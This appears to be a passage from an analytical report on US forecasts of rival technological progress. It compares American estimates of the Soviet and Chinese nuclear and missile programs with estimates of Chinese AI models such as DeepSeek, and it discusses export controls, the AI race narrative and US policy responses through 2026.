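A third view is that the controls do slow China down but may make Americans overconfident. Winter-Levy wrote that DeepSeek had cast doubt on the most optimistic theory of the controls, that they could keep China from training any highly capable model, but not on the more realistic theory that they could slow China down. Gerard DiPippo of RAND, whom CSIS quotes with approval, warned policymakers against believing that China was "down and out" or being surprised by its breakthroughs.

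Eric Schmidt, who had put the American lead at two or three years, said in November 2024 that China's progress shocked him because he had thought the chip restrictions would hold it back. Contrary Research still describes the aim of the controls as preventing Chinese labs from training frontier models at all. But Raimondo, who had run the controls, said in December 2024 that trying to hold China back was a "fool's errand". Other forecasters who expected a long lead also had other reasons, such as Chinese censorship. The controls contributed to some Americans' overconfidence, but there is too little public evidence to show that they were its main cause.

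Denying China chips should work for longer than denying the Soviets uranium ore did. The Soviets could look for ore at home and in the countries they occupied, and the ore they found did not become obsolete. Chips have to be manufactured, with machines and memory that China struggles to make, and Nvidia sells better ones every year, so a factory that matches today's chip is behind again by the time it reaches full output. But the compute needed for any given level of AI falls every year, whereas the plutonium needed for a first bomb was fixed. A chip shortage therefore delays a country in reaching each level, but will rarely stop it on its own. China's chip supply is also hard to estimate, as Soviet ore was in 1949, because analysts have to guess at smuggling and rentals, which may be a large part of the total.

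The formula above suggests that if China had to rely on its own chips and the American advantage in compute grew from seven times to 25, the lag would rise from eight months to about 14. At 100 times, it would be 20 months. Such leads would be valuable and would support the case for the controls, but they are shorter than the two or three years that Schmidt took for granted when Chinese companies could still rent American chips abroad.

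Moonshot's worst case looks similar. If it went from releasing a model every six months to releasing one a year, its newest model would be six months old on average instead of three. That alone would add three months to its average lag. A shortage of compute might also make each model weaker, but the company still expects to release them.

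## How did Washington react to DeepSeek, and was it an overreaction?

Like the chip controls, several American policies that look like responses to DeepSeek began before anyone in Washington was talking about it. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, published 32 recommendations on 19 November 2024, the day before DeepSeek released the preview of its reasoning model. According to MeriTalk, the top recommendation was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as people at every kind of mental work.

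On 20 January 2025, the day R1 came out, Trump repealed President Biden's executive order on AI. He had promised the repeal before returning to office, as Responsible Statecraft noted at the time. The next day OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to invest $500 billion in American data centers over four years. OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) says that construction in Texas was already under way. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* dates another Trump order, on removing barriers to American leadership in AI, to 23 January. All of this came before Nvidia's shares fell on 27 January.

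### "Wake-up call" and "Sputnik moment"

On the day the market fell, Trump told House Republicans that DeepSeek "should be a wake-up call for our industries". According to The Hill's *Trump*, he added that it could be "very much a positive development", because companies might not need to spend so many billions. Meyer (2025) thought DeepSeek had blindsided the administration as well as investors. If so, the surprise mostly gave officials a new argument for what they were already doing.

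Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes David Sacks, then Trump's AI czar, as saying R1 showed that Trump was right to rescind Biden's order. Sacks said the order had "hamstrung" American companies without regard to whether China would do the same. This was a poor argument. Biden's order had told developers to report their safety tests to the government if they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. An American company could have used 30 times as much compute as DeepSeek used for V3 without reaching that reporting threshold. China already made companies register chatbots with the government before offering them to the public.

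The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI companies, called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", a comparison that *Marc Andreessen warns Chinese ChatGPT rival DeepSeek is 'AI's Sputnik moment'* (Hetzner, 2025) reported on the morning of 27 January. Four days later Rampell (2025), writing for Andreessen's firm in *Why DeepSeek Is a Gift to the American People*, recalled that the alarm over Sputnik in 1957 had led to the Moon landing. Zakaria, in *DeepSeek has created a 21st-century Sputnik moment*, thought the episode was in some ways bigger than Sputnik because the rival was a private company and not just a state program.

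Others questioned the Sputnik comparison. Malik (2025) wrote in *DeepSeek and the Not-So-Sputnik Moment* that it revealed more about American neuroses than about DeepSeek. Yasir Atalan pointed out in CSIS's *DeepSeek’s Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race* that Sputnik owed little to American technology, whereas DeepSeek ran on American chips. Huw Roberts wrote for RUSI that a real Sputnik moment would require China to pull ahead, either by using AI better across its economy or by finding a different way to build it. Alice Han suggested in Engelsberg Ideas' *China’s AI Sputnik moment is not what it seems* that the real Sputnik moment was China's, in 2016, when AlphaGo, a program from an American-owned company, beat a human champion at the board game Go.

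The comparison to Sputnik fits the public's reaction better than the government's, since DeepSeek led to nothing on the scale of NASA or the National Defense Education Act of 1958.

### Banned devices and a three-month lead

Government offices acted fastest against the DeepSeek app. The Navy told its personnel not to use it, Texas banned it from state devices on 31 January, and in February two members of Congress introduced a bill to ban it from federal ones. These precautions were sensible because the app sent users' data to servers in China, a risk that did not depend on how advanced the model was.

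In April the House Select Committee on China published a bipartisan report that called DeepSeek a serious threat to national security. In *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), the committee said DeepSeek passed Americans' data to the Chinese Communist Party and shaped its answers to fit the party's propaganda. It recommended wider export controls, better enforcement and preparations for "strategic surprise related to advanced AI", according to PYMNTS's *House Select Committee Says DeepSeek Is Threat to US Security*.

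The committee's report opened with an estimate of the American lead, which HSToday's *U.S. House Select Committee Report* gives as probably closer to three months than the often-cited 18. Epoch AI's average is seven months, which would make the committee's figure about four months too low and the 18-month figure 11 months too high. Three months was still defensible that winter, because R1 had followed o1 so quickly.

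### Companies and the Action Plan

Companies had been warning about China for years. Transformer reports that in 2017 OpenAI's Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. The day after Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang, whose company Scale AI had Pentagon contracts, took out a full-page ad in *The Washington Post* telling the new president that "America Must Win the AI War".

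After DeepSeek, the warnings were easier to believe. When the administration asked for advice on its AI plan, OpenAI's submission mentioned China more than 30 times and brought it into every proposal. It cited China as a reason to build data centers faster, have the government use more AI, and loosen copyright limits on training data.

The administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, opens by saying that the United States is in a race for "global dominance" in AI. The plan called for less regulation, faster approval of data centers, more government purchases of AI and pressure on states not to pass their own AI rules. *The Myth of the AI Race*, in Foreign Affairs, criticized the plan for treating AI as a contest with one finish line and one winner.

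Most of this would probably have been in the plan without DeepSeek. The most likely exception is its support for American open-weight models, since the best-known open-weight model was now Chinese. The plan also required CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, which led to the September 2025 comparison. The administration talked constantly about a race, and it also funded measurements that outsiders could use to check its claims.

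### Is there a race?

Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl warned against this kind of alarm two and a half years before R1. *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’*, their 2022 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, described two American "sprints" against rivals who were not sprinting. These were the missile gap and the Manhattan Project, since Hitler had decided against a crash program for a bomb in June 1942. They accepted that American scientists had been right to go ahead given what they knew then, and concluded that governments should put more effort into finding out what rivals are doing.

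They feared that AI would be especially prone to such mistakes, because software is hard to inspect and, as the AI expert Missy Cummings had argued, progress in it is easy to fake. That is a good reason to distrust announcements about secret systems, but anyone could download and test R1. Alarmed Americans in January 2025 therefore had much better evidence about DeepSeek than Senator Symington ever had about Soviet missiles.

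Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, goes further and calls the race a "dangerous fiction". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a fuller version of this argument, which holds that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win and the only real race to AGI is among companies based mainly in the United States. Many people who talk about a race with China also stand to gain from it.

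A May 2026 article in Transformer, based on a paper with Ó hÉigeartaigh, gives the evidence from the Chinese side. China's main plan for AI, the AI+ Initiative, is about using AI throughout the economy and does not mention AGI. The five-year plan of March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI. The government has also not moved to gather the country's scarce chips in one place, which a state program to build AGI would need. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told the House committee in April 2026 that China was running several AI races, including one for efficiency.

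Not everyone reads China this way. In Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race?*, David Edelman thought that China did have a political and economic imperative centered on a race, but that in the United States the word was more often used to justify policies already chosen. Atalan suspected that the Chinese government had arranged for several companies to announce strong models just before the Lunar New Year of 2025, though companies had an obvious reason to finish before a long holiday anyway.

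The evidence about Beijing's plans casts doubt on the common claim that China is making an all-out effort to reach AGI first and so gain a permanent advantage. It is much weaker evidence that the competition is imaginary. DeepSeek's founder wanted to build AGI regardless of the five-year plan, and Chinese models are a few months behind whatever anyone's motives are.

The charge that talk of a race with China serves AI companies is well supported. Andreessen has said that when he mentions China, policymakers who had favored regulating AI start talking about beating the Chinese. In 2024 his firm paid for a website warning that a California safety bill would "let China take the lead on AI". But the charge proves less than it seems to, because companies draw opposite conclusions from the same threat. Anthropic uses it to argue for tighter chip controls, and Nvidia has used it to argue for selling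 more chips.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how officials and companies in both countries use national security to argue against rules at home. Talk of a race may also weaken the people in China who want rules. At a conference in Shanghai in the summer of 2025, one Chinese participant said that the Action Plan's first line made it very hard for them to argue for safeguards. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that even if China is not racing now, it may feel compelled to start. This danger is plausible, since the American and Soviet hydrogen bomb programs may have spurred each other, but the evidence so far is mostly anecdotal.

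### Too little, or the wrong thing

Other critics think the United States did too little. In 2026 Anthropic wrote that Chinese developers had stayed close behind because Americans left gaps in the chip controls and failed to stop distillation. It thought that fixing both might "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months. By the rough formula relating compute to lead time, a 12-month lead would require 16 times as much compute as the rival has, and a 24-month lead 256 times as much. Stopping distillation could help even without more compute, but a 24-month lead looks very optimistic.

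Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) rejects the idea of locking in a lead. It argues that Washington's defining error has been hubris, including assuming that other governments will readily give up some sovereignty to get American technology. An article in Lawfare argues that knowledge leaks, so a leader who speeds up also speeds up its followers. If that is right, removing safety rules to go faster would help the United States less than it seems.

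A third group thinks Washington is watching the wrong measure. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argued that a country with limited compute can still train a few excellent models, so test scores hide the American advantage in how many models it can train and how widely it can run them. Roberts had the opposite worry, that Chinese companies would get more value out of slightly worse models. Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations made a related point in Froman's *DeepSeek* (2025), that most countries want cheap, useful AI soon and care little about AGI. The Action Plan did try to spread American technology abroad, so this criticism applies more to the alarm of January 2025 than to the policy that followed.

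### What would an overcorrection look like?

The missile gap was easy to recognize as an overcorrection once satellites had photographed enough of the Soviet Union. In AI, an overcorrection would be spending or deregulation justified by a lead or gap that measurements do not support.

AI spending has been enormous. Chan's testimony cites a forecast that big American technology companies would invest about $650 billion in AI in 2026. But this spending is not clearly an overreaction to DeepSeek, because Stargate came before the alarm and these companies are mostly afraid of losing to one another. DeepSeek's low costs were, if anything, a reason to spend less.

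Deregulation comes closer to being an overreaction. On 21 May 2026 Trump called off the signing of an AI order a few hours before the ceremony. The order included measures to defend government networks and would have set up a voluntary system for officials to see new models before release. Fortune's *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI* (2026) reports that he was worried about losing the American edge. "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," he said, and he did not want to get in the way of that. He may also have called it off because several chief executives could not attend, as Nextgov was told (*White House postpones signing of AI executive order*, 2026).

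Trump was right that the United States was ahead. CAISI put the lead at about eight months that year. What the measurements do not support is the idea that a voluntary review would put it at risk. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the specific rules safety advocates want would affect the race by perhaps 1 or 2 percent. If that means losing 2 percent of effective compute, which grows 16-fold a year in the formula above, the lead would shrink by

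$$\Delta L = \frac{-\ln 0.98}{\ln 16} \approx 0.007 \text{ years}$$

or less than three days. The estimate is one blogger's, but it could be ten times too low and the loss would still be about a month.

This overcorrection did not last long. By 2 June Trump had signed an order that asks but does not require companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess their most advanced models before release, according to Cameron (2026), *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*. That same month the administration banned two of Anthropic's best models for a couple of weeks because it feared users could get around their cybersecurity safeguards. It would hardly have done that if it cared only about staying ahead of China. It had to use export control law for the ban because Congress had passed no AI safety law. That is largely because Congress is divided,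 but the administration has not pressed for such a law either, and its draft order for an industry-run regulator stalled in 2026, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

In January 2025 Sacks defended deregulation because the race was close, and in 2026 Trump defended it because the United States was ahead. The two arguments are compatible if a lead is worth protecting whatever its size, but then no estimate of its size could change the policy.

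Competition with China is a much stronger argument against a long halt. On 12 September 2026 Amodei called on AI companies to slow down together, and Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis backed him. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Trump refused, saying "Whoever wins AI, wins", and called the companies' fears a hoax. If only American developers stopped for eight months, Chinese developers could erase the entire measured American lead. Amodei, however, had asked for common standards among democracies and negotiations with China. Whether Beijing would agree depends on its intentions, which are what Americans know least about.

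## How far did low opinions of rivals' inventiveness cause the errors?

Americans have also had to guess how inventive their rivals are, and they have often guessed too low. Before the surprises of 1949 and 1957, generals, scientists and a president said that the Soviets were poor engineers or could not think for themselves. This contempt may not have caused the bad forecasts, because a forecaster who thinks little of a rival can still have other reasons for predicting a late date.

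### Pilots, suitcases and free men

The habit of dismissing rivals' inventiveness was older than the atomic bomb. In 1939 the American naval writer Fletcher Pratt wrote that the Japanese were daring but incompetent pilots, and repeated theories that blamed bad eyesight and inner-ear defects. Many Western officers also thought Japanese designers could only copy foreign aircraft. In September 1940 Japan's new Zero fighters shot down more than a dozen Chinese planes without a loss in one battle near Chongqing. Claire Chennault, an American adviser to the Chinese air force, sent warnings home, but the Zero still shocked Allied pilots in December 1941. Some Americans then claimed it was a copy of an American plane.

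American industrialists talked about Soviet workers in a similar way. On 21 May 1945, G. W. Read of DuPont, which built the American plutonium plant, told General Groves by telephone that Soviet workers at an ammonia plant in Moscow had let the machinery "pound itself to death" (Houghton, *The Principal Uncertainty*, 2013). He thought the Soviets would not live long enough to build a plutonium plant, but they had a production reactor running three years later.

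That November Groves told a Senate committee that his forecast of 15 to 20 years for a Soviet bomb might be too short, because the Soviet system would not produce men brave enough to make the necessary mistakes. A joke of the period was that the Soviets would have to perfect the suitcase before they could use one to smuggle an atomic bomb into an American city.

Houghton writes that President Truman was convinced that "those Asiatics" would never match American science. The phrase comes from the physicist Herbert York, who advised Eisenhower, not Truman, so it may be secondhand. In public, however, Truman (1949) reminded Americans that no single nation could have a monopoly of atomic weapons. But in January 1953, days after leaving office, he told a reporter he was not convinced that the Soviets had a working atomic bomb, although the United States had detected three Soviet tests by then.

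Others blamed the Soviet system more than the Soviet people. Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, argued in August 1945 that people living under oppression could not be as mentally alert as people with a free press. Vannevar Bush wrote in a 1949 book that the Soviets lacked "the resourcefulness of free men", and the same year he led the panel that confirmed the first Soviet nuclear test.

There was some evidence that ideology was holding back Soviet science. Stalin's government had backed Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected genetics, and the country's leading geneticist, Nikolai Vavilov, had died in prison. In April 1949 the sociologist Lewis Feuer warned that Marxist philosophy was holding back Soviet physics too, since Lysenko's followers distrusted any science based on probability, which includes quantum mechanics. The Soviets tested their first atomic bomb four months later.

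### Who got the credit

After Truman announced the Soviet bomb test, Americans looked for explanations that did not require good Soviet scientists. Houghton lists six that came up at a congressional hearing in October 1949 or soon after it: the Soviets had learned the secret from the Smyth report, had started years earlier than anyone thought, had stolen the design, had obtained uranium from America or from their satellites, had ignored safety, or had relied on captured Germans. CIA director Roscoe Hillenkoetter warned the committee against thinking that Soviet scientists "are dumb or something", but most of the hearing went into looking for other causes.

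Several of these explanations were partly true, and Fuchs's spying was important, but they were poor excuses for the forecast. *The New York Times* suggested that the Soviets had probably been working on the bomb since 1939 and had therefore needed ten years, not four. An earlier start would make Soviet scientists look slower, but the forecast of 1953 would still be wrong.

The habit of crediting others for Soviet advances lasted. General John Medaris, who ran the Army's missile program, recalled that until Sputnik it was fashionable to assume that Soviet scientists depended on a few captured Germans. A CIA-published review of a Fuchs biography still calls the 1949 test the "direct result" of Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project. That is too strong, because the Soviets still had to produce the plutonium for the bomb.

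Samuel Goudsmit, the physicist who led the scientific side of the American search for a German bomb, had blamed the German failure on dictatorship, but in December 1949 he warned *The New York Times* against explaining away the Soviet success. He had a letter from July 1943 in which a German official assured Hermann Göring that the Americans "cannot have a surprise in store for us".

### Did contempt set the dates?

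From 1955 the agencies credited the Soviet Union with hundreds of bombers, and later missiles, that it never built. If contempt for Soviet ability had driven their estimates, those estimates should have stayed too low.

Bush thought a dictatorship could turn out weapons in great quantities but would do badly in new fields. That belief could explain both the late date predicted for the Soviet bomb and the overestimate of Soviet bombers, but it fits the missile gap badly, since ICBMs were also a new field. Groves believed nearly the reverse, that Soviet physicists could work out the science within a few years but Soviet industry could not build the plants. These two low opinions contradicted each other but supported the same conclusion, so at least one of them looks more like a justification for a late date than the reason for it.

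In *Book Review Roundtable* (Jackson, Gallagher and colleagues), a discussion of Houghton's later book on the same subject, Nancy Gallagher argues that Groves and his allies clung to a slow Soviet timetable because it helped their case against sharing control of atomic energy. An American government that expected to keep its monopoly for 20 years had little reason to give it up in a treaty. This plausibly explains what Groves told Congress. It explains the CIA's estimates less well, because the agency's analysts gave their dates to Truman in secret and had no treaty to defeat.

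We would also expect a stereotype to survive evidence against it. This one did in some people, including Truman and the Navy's intelligence chief, who doubted the Soviet bomb for years. It faded much faster among the CIA's scientific analysts. In *CIA's Analysis of Soviet Science and Technology*, Smith reprints a memo on guided missiles dated 12 October 1949, less than three weeks after Truman announced the Soviet test. In forecasting a Soviet air-to-air missile, the analysts appear to have assumed that Soviet scientists were as good as American ones and were also getting help from spies. That was a sensible way to forecast, but nobody had applied it to the bomb.

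By October 1956, a year before Sputnik, all the agencies had agreed on a respectful view of Soviet science. In CIA's *Capabilities and Trends of Soviet Science and Technology* (1956), a National Intelligence Estimate, they judged the best Soviet scientists in at least some strategic fields to be "as gifted and competent as the best in the West". They ranked Soviet nuclear physics second only to America's and noted that the Soviets had built modern weapons to their own designs. They found that dogma like Lysenko's had done little serious harm outside biology. They expected fewer breakthroughs from the Soviets because the West had more first-rate scientists and more resources, which analysts could check.

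This complicates Houghton's argument that the refusal to give Soviet science its due weakened American scientific intelligence until Sputnik forced a change. He is right that the intelligence was weak. A 1952 internal survey of the CIA's scientific office reported "abysmal gaps" in its knowledge of Soviet research. But analysts can respect a rival's scientists and still know very little about their work. According to the Wilson Center, a 1951 CIA working paper on Soviet heavy water shows that the agency's analysts had still not learned that the Soviets had made their plutonium in a graphite reactor. Their interest in heavy water did not imply a low opinion of Soviet scientists. The Soviet thermonuclear test of August 1953 then surprised Washington again.

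In the discussion by Jackson and colleagues, Timothy McDonnell argues that a lack of access to information explains much of the failure. In Germany, American scientists had followed the army into laboratories and questioned the physicists. They couldn't do that in the Soviet Union, whatever they thought of its scientists. Gallagher and a third reviewer, Joshua Rovner, put more blame on the exclusion of outside scientists from government work after the war, which left officials' wrong assumptions unchallenged.

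If contempt came from ignorance, people who knew the Soviets better should have forecast an earlier bomb, and many did. Pyotr Kapitza had spent more than a decade at Cambridge, Yuli Khariton had taken his doctorate there, and Igor Kurchatov had built one of the first cyclotrons (a type of particle accelerator) outside California. A committee of Manhattan Project scientists under James Franck wrote in June 1945 that the Soviets would need three or four years. The physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz wrote in 1946 that another country could build a bomb in about five years.

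But Oppenheimer knew Kapitza personally, and in 1948 he still expected the Soviets to be without a bomb for a long time, which he later called "a bad guess". Arthur Compton, another leader of the wartime project, said that year that he would not be surprised if they had none before 1970. Gordin points out in *How Long Until Armageddon?* that the people with the most access to secrets tended to give the longest forecasts. Groves knew how hard the American plants had been to build and how much of the world's uranium he controlled. Gordin argues that he was also right about what would slow the Soviets down most. But he failed to allow for Stalin's power to force a ruined economy to build the plants anyway.

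### The German comparison

The best evidence that reputations affected the forecasts comes from earlier estimates of Germany's bomb program. During the war, Groves and the scientists around him admired German physics and feared that Germany was ahead. They spent heavily on finding out whether it was, and Rovner notes that they repeatedly played down signs that Germany had no large project. After the war, many of the same people thought little of Soviet industry and expected the Soviet bomb to come late. They knew little about either program, and both times they erred in the direction of the rival's reputation.

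The two cases differed in more than reputation. Overlooking a German bomb in 1944 might have lost the war, so it made sense to assume the worst, whereas in 1946 the danger from a Soviet bomb seemed years away. German scientists had also discovered fission. The comparison therefore suggests that contempt mattered but doesn't show how much.

The CIA's forecast of mid-1953 for the first Soviet bomb was about three and a half years later than the date its analysts had reached in June 1947 by assuming the Soviets would match the American pace. Contempt for Soviet scientists can explain only part of that gap, because belief in a uranium shortage, faith in export controls and ignorance also contributed. In the estimates, analysts gave the uranium shortage as their reason and hardly mentioned any low opinion of the scientists. Nobody can say how much each cause contributed, but contempt probably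 did more to keep Americans from looking hard at the Soviet program than to make the forecast too late.

### The copies were real

People who called the Soviets copyists had a good case. In 1944, three American B-29 bombers made emergency landings in the Soviet Far East after raids on Japanese targets, and the Soviets kept them. Stalin ordered Andrei Tupolev's design bureau to reproduce the plane, and the result, the Tu-4, first flew in May 1947. The engineers used a Soviet engine and Soviet guns but copied most of the rest as closely as they could.

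The first Soviet atomic bomb was also a copy, and The New York Review of Books reports that scientists who built it have conceded this. According to the 1956 estimate, captured equipment, German specialists and Western publications had saved the Soviets several years in some fields.

However, the Soviet Union's ability to copy the B-29 showed that it was not backward. Tupolev's engineers had to make thousands of parts in metric sizes, and Soviet factories had to learn to produce materials and instruments they had never made before. The Soviets displayed the copy, the Tu-4, at an air show in August 1947. Ten months later, Groves was still telling magazine readers that the Soviets lacked the precision industry for an atomic bomb. He added that if someone handed them the complete American blueprints, they would waste a couple of years looking for a trick.

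Copying was also a reason to expect a Soviet bomb sooner. About 300 scientists at Los Alamos made this point in a September 1945 memo. The Americans had taken six and a half years from the discovery of fission to a bomb, and for much of that time nobody knew whether a bomb would work. Gordin puts the building effort at three and a half years. A follower could skip most of the other three years because Hiroshima had shown that a bomb would work.

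A follower also knows which methods to avoid. The Americans backed several at once and spent roughly $1.9 billion, of which only about a fifth went to their plutonium works at Hanford. A country that wanted one bomb quickly could put its money into plutonium and leave the other methods for later, which is how the Soviets got their first bomb.

The strongest objection to this argument is Gordin's observation that no country has ever built a bomb faster than the Manhattan Project did. If followers have such an advantage, somebody should have beaten the Americans by now. The likely answer is that the Americans tried their methods in parallel. Someone who tries three methods in turn and succeeds with the last takes three times as long as a follower who goes straight to it, while someone who tries all three at once takes no longer than the follower but also pays for two failures. Followers of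 the Americans therefore mainly saved money. The Tu-4 fits this pattern, since Tupolev needed about two years from Stalin's order to the first flight, about as long as Boeing had needed from the order for prototypes.

The CIA should have expected the Soviets, despite their poorer economy, to come close to the American pace but not beat it, as long as Stalin was willing to pay for the program. Anyone who really believed that the Soviets relied on theft and imitation had a reason to forecast a bomb in 1949 or 1950. Yet most people who held that belief forecast a later bomb and brought up the copying afterwards.

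But a rival's copying is a poor guide to what it will do next. In September 1951 the Soviets tested an improved bomb of their own design, which yielded 38 kilotons, nearly twice as much as the copy. Six years later they launched a satellite before there was an American one to copy. As far as anyone has shown, China had no foreign hydrogen bomb design to work from, yet it went from its first uranium bomb to a hydrogen bomb in less than half the time the Americans had taken.

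### From zero to one

The modern form of the stereotype is a saying in the technology business that the United States is good at going from zero to one, meaning invention, and China at going from one to 100, meaning turning inventions into products. The Diplomat's *China's DeepSeek Is America's AI Sputnik Moment* called this a deep-rooted assumption that DeepSeek's models were upending. Some Chinese people shared it. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in July 2024 that the real gap between the two countries was not a year or two but the difference between originality and imitation.

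The saying was already doubtful in 2015. That year four researchers at Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing published a way to train much deeper neural networks. In an ordinary network each layer replaces its input $x$ with something new. In theirs, each layer only adds a correction:

$$y = x + F(x)$$

A layer that has nothing useful to contribute can learn to make $F(x)$ close to zero and pass its input along, so adding layers no longer ruins training. Nearly all large language models now use these residual connections, and the paper is one of the most cited of the century. Since an American company paid for the work, it is better evidence about Chinese researchers than about Chinese companies.

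Developers abroad soon adopted a method DeepSeek published in February 2024, which scores each of a model's solutions against the others in the same group. The French company Mistral used a version of it for its first reasoning model in June 2025, and the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle did the same for Olmo 3 that November. Mistral also built its Large 3 model on a design very close to that of DeepSeek's V3, including the compressed attention memory. These developers had other methods to choose from, so they presumably thought DeepSeek's were better or cheaper.

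R1 is harder to judge. OpenAI had shown that reasoning models worked but had not explained how it trained them. Mark Chen, who led research at OpenAI, wrote in January 2025 that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. His acknowledgement was generous, since OpenAI was about to accuse DeepSeek of distillation. By his account, DeepSeek knew that reasoning models were possible and worked out the method alone, as Chinese physicists had with the hydrogen bomb.

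The saying is still partly true. Researchers at Google invented the transformer, the basic design of nearly all language models, and OpenAI released the first widely used reasoning model. DeepSeek's scoring method simplifies one that OpenAI published in 2017. The Chinese inventions that others have adopted since 2024 mostly make an existing kind of model cheaper or easier to train. But this comparison could be unfair to either side, because leading American companies now publish little about their methods. Outsiders cannot tell how many of DeepSeek's ideas those companies had already discovered in secret, or how many they have since borrowed.

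A country that only ever improved on others' inventions could still stay seven months behind the leader indefinitely, so doubts about Chinese originality were never a good reason to forecast a gap of two or three years. Those doubts are more relevant to forecasting whether Chinese developers could take the lead, since a company in front has nobody to copy.

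## Are rival programs underestimated more often than they are overestimated?

The famous cases make underestimation look more common than it is. Joe-1, Sputnik, China's first bomb and DeepSeek's R1 are famous because they surprised people, which a program that arrives late does not do. When a rival fails to test a bomb in the year analysts expected, the analysts push their estimate to a later year, usually in a secret document, and few people remember the original date.

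This selection can make even-handed forecasts look lopsided. If $p$ is the true share of errors that are underestimates, and underestimates and overestimates become famous with chances $a$ and $b$, the share of underestimates among the famous errors is

$$\frac{pa}{pa+(1-p)b}$$

Suppose analysts underestimate rival programs as often as they overestimate them. If 80 percent of the underestimates become famous but only 10 percent of the overestimates do, then 89 percent of the famous errors are underestimates.

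Overestimates become famous when a government spends heavily or goes to war because of them, as with the missile gap and Iraq's supposed weapons in 2003. Correct forecasts almost never become famous, and Alex Bollfrass, who studied Cold War nuclear intelligence, points out in Good Authority that inquiries and news investigations expose failures rather than routine competence.

### The German bomb and the later cases

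The German atomic bomb program is a forgotten case of overestimation. In August 1943 the physicists Hans Bethe and Edward Teller warned Oppenheimer that Germany might have enough material for many bombs by the end of the year. Germany never built one, and its physicists never got a reactor to sustain a chain reaction. In November 1944, Samuel Goudsmit's team found papers in Strasbourg showing that the German work was still at an early stage. According to Jackson and colleagues, Americans became confident that there was no German bomb only after they gained access to German scientists.

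A review in War on the Rocks counts the German bomb program as a success for American intelligence, which did eventually conclude that Germany was well behind. That description fits the final judgment but not the earlier fear of a German lead. Because that fear helped produce the American bomb, few people had a reason to investigate the mistake.

The table sets the German case beside the later ones.

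| Program | Forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| German bomb | August 1943: material for bombs possible by the end of 1943 | No bomb | Overestimate, with no date to measure from |
| Soviet bomb | 1948–49: most probably mid-1953 | August 1949 | Underestimate, 46 months |
| Soviet heavy bombers | March 1956: 700 by mid-1959 | 180–205 in October 1963 | Overestimate, more than 3 times |
| Sputnik | March 1957: possible in 1957 | October 1957 | About right |
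| Soviet ICBMs | February 1960: 140–200 launchers in mid-1961 | 4 | Overestimate, 35–50 times |
| Soviet shorter-range missiles | August 1960: about 250 launchers through 1965 | About 675 launch positions by October 1963 | Underestimate, by more than half |
| Chinese bomb | August 1964: probably after 1964 | October 1964 | Underestimate, a few months |
| Chinese hydrogen bomb | April 1962: not in the 1960s | June 1967 | Underestimate, at least 2½ years |
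| Chinese ICBM | March 1967: a few in 1971 | 1981 | Overestimate, about 10 years |
| Chinese AI models | 2023–24: two to three years behind | About seven months behind | Underestimate, about 1½ to 2½ years |

The table shows five underestimates, four overestimates and one forecast that was about right, but these counts depend on which forecast is used for each program. Using the agencies' July 1963 forecast of the Chinese bomb, which was good, would give four underestimates, four overestimates and two forecasts that were about right. For the Soviet bomb, Houghton (2014), in *(W)Archives*, reports that the agencies expected it in 1953, Groves expected it to take 20 years, and Truman said "never", so the size of the error depends on whose forecast counts as the American one.

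The ten cases disprove the claim that errors are always in the same direction, but they are weak evidence of how often each error occurs. Even if the nine errors were a random sample, finding five underestimates would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 20 to 85 percent. They are not a random sample, since most of them are in the table because somebody was alarmed.

### Counting nuclear forecasts

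To avoid this problem, researchers can pick the programs first and then look up the forecasts. The political scientists Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount did this for nuclear weapons, examining American intelligence on 16 of the 25 states thought to have tried to build them. *Misunderestimation* (2006), an early version of the study they published in 2014, found that the United States had overestimated programs much more often than it had underestimated them or got them right. Koch's 2010 article in a University of Chicago magazine, *Weapons grade*, reports that Montgomery counted nine overestimates among the 16, including Libya, North Korea and Iran.

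Montgomery and Mount tested explanations based on policy, culture, organizations and institutions, and mostly blamed policy. In Montgomery's account of North Korea, American warnings grew more ominous in the early 2000s as relations worsened. Analysts said the country had a program to enrich uranium with centrifuges, a claim Montgomery considered dubious.

Later evidence weakened that example. In November 2010 North Korea showed Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos, a modern enrichment plant that his hosts said had 2,000 centrifuges. The earlier warnings were right that a program existed, though they may still have exaggerated its pace. With only 16 countries in the sample, reclassifying a few could alter the result.

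Programs that never produced a bomb also add to the count of overestimates, because every date anyone gave for their first bomb was too early. Some of these programs, such as Taiwan's and South Korea's, stopped largely because the United States pressured those governments. A forecast that sets off such pressure may look like an overestimate when it was a useful warning. *How Good Is Your Batting Average?* (Marchio, 2016) reports that CIA reviewers noticed the same problem in their estimates on India. They wrote that changes in American policy after an estimate, or even because of it, had kept some forecast events from happening.

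Bollfrass reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Montgomery and Mount. He compared how well American, British, East German and West German intelligence tracked nuclear programs during the Cold War. By his calculations, underestimates since the 1960s were ten times as common as overestimates, though American and British estimates were right well over 90 percent of the time.

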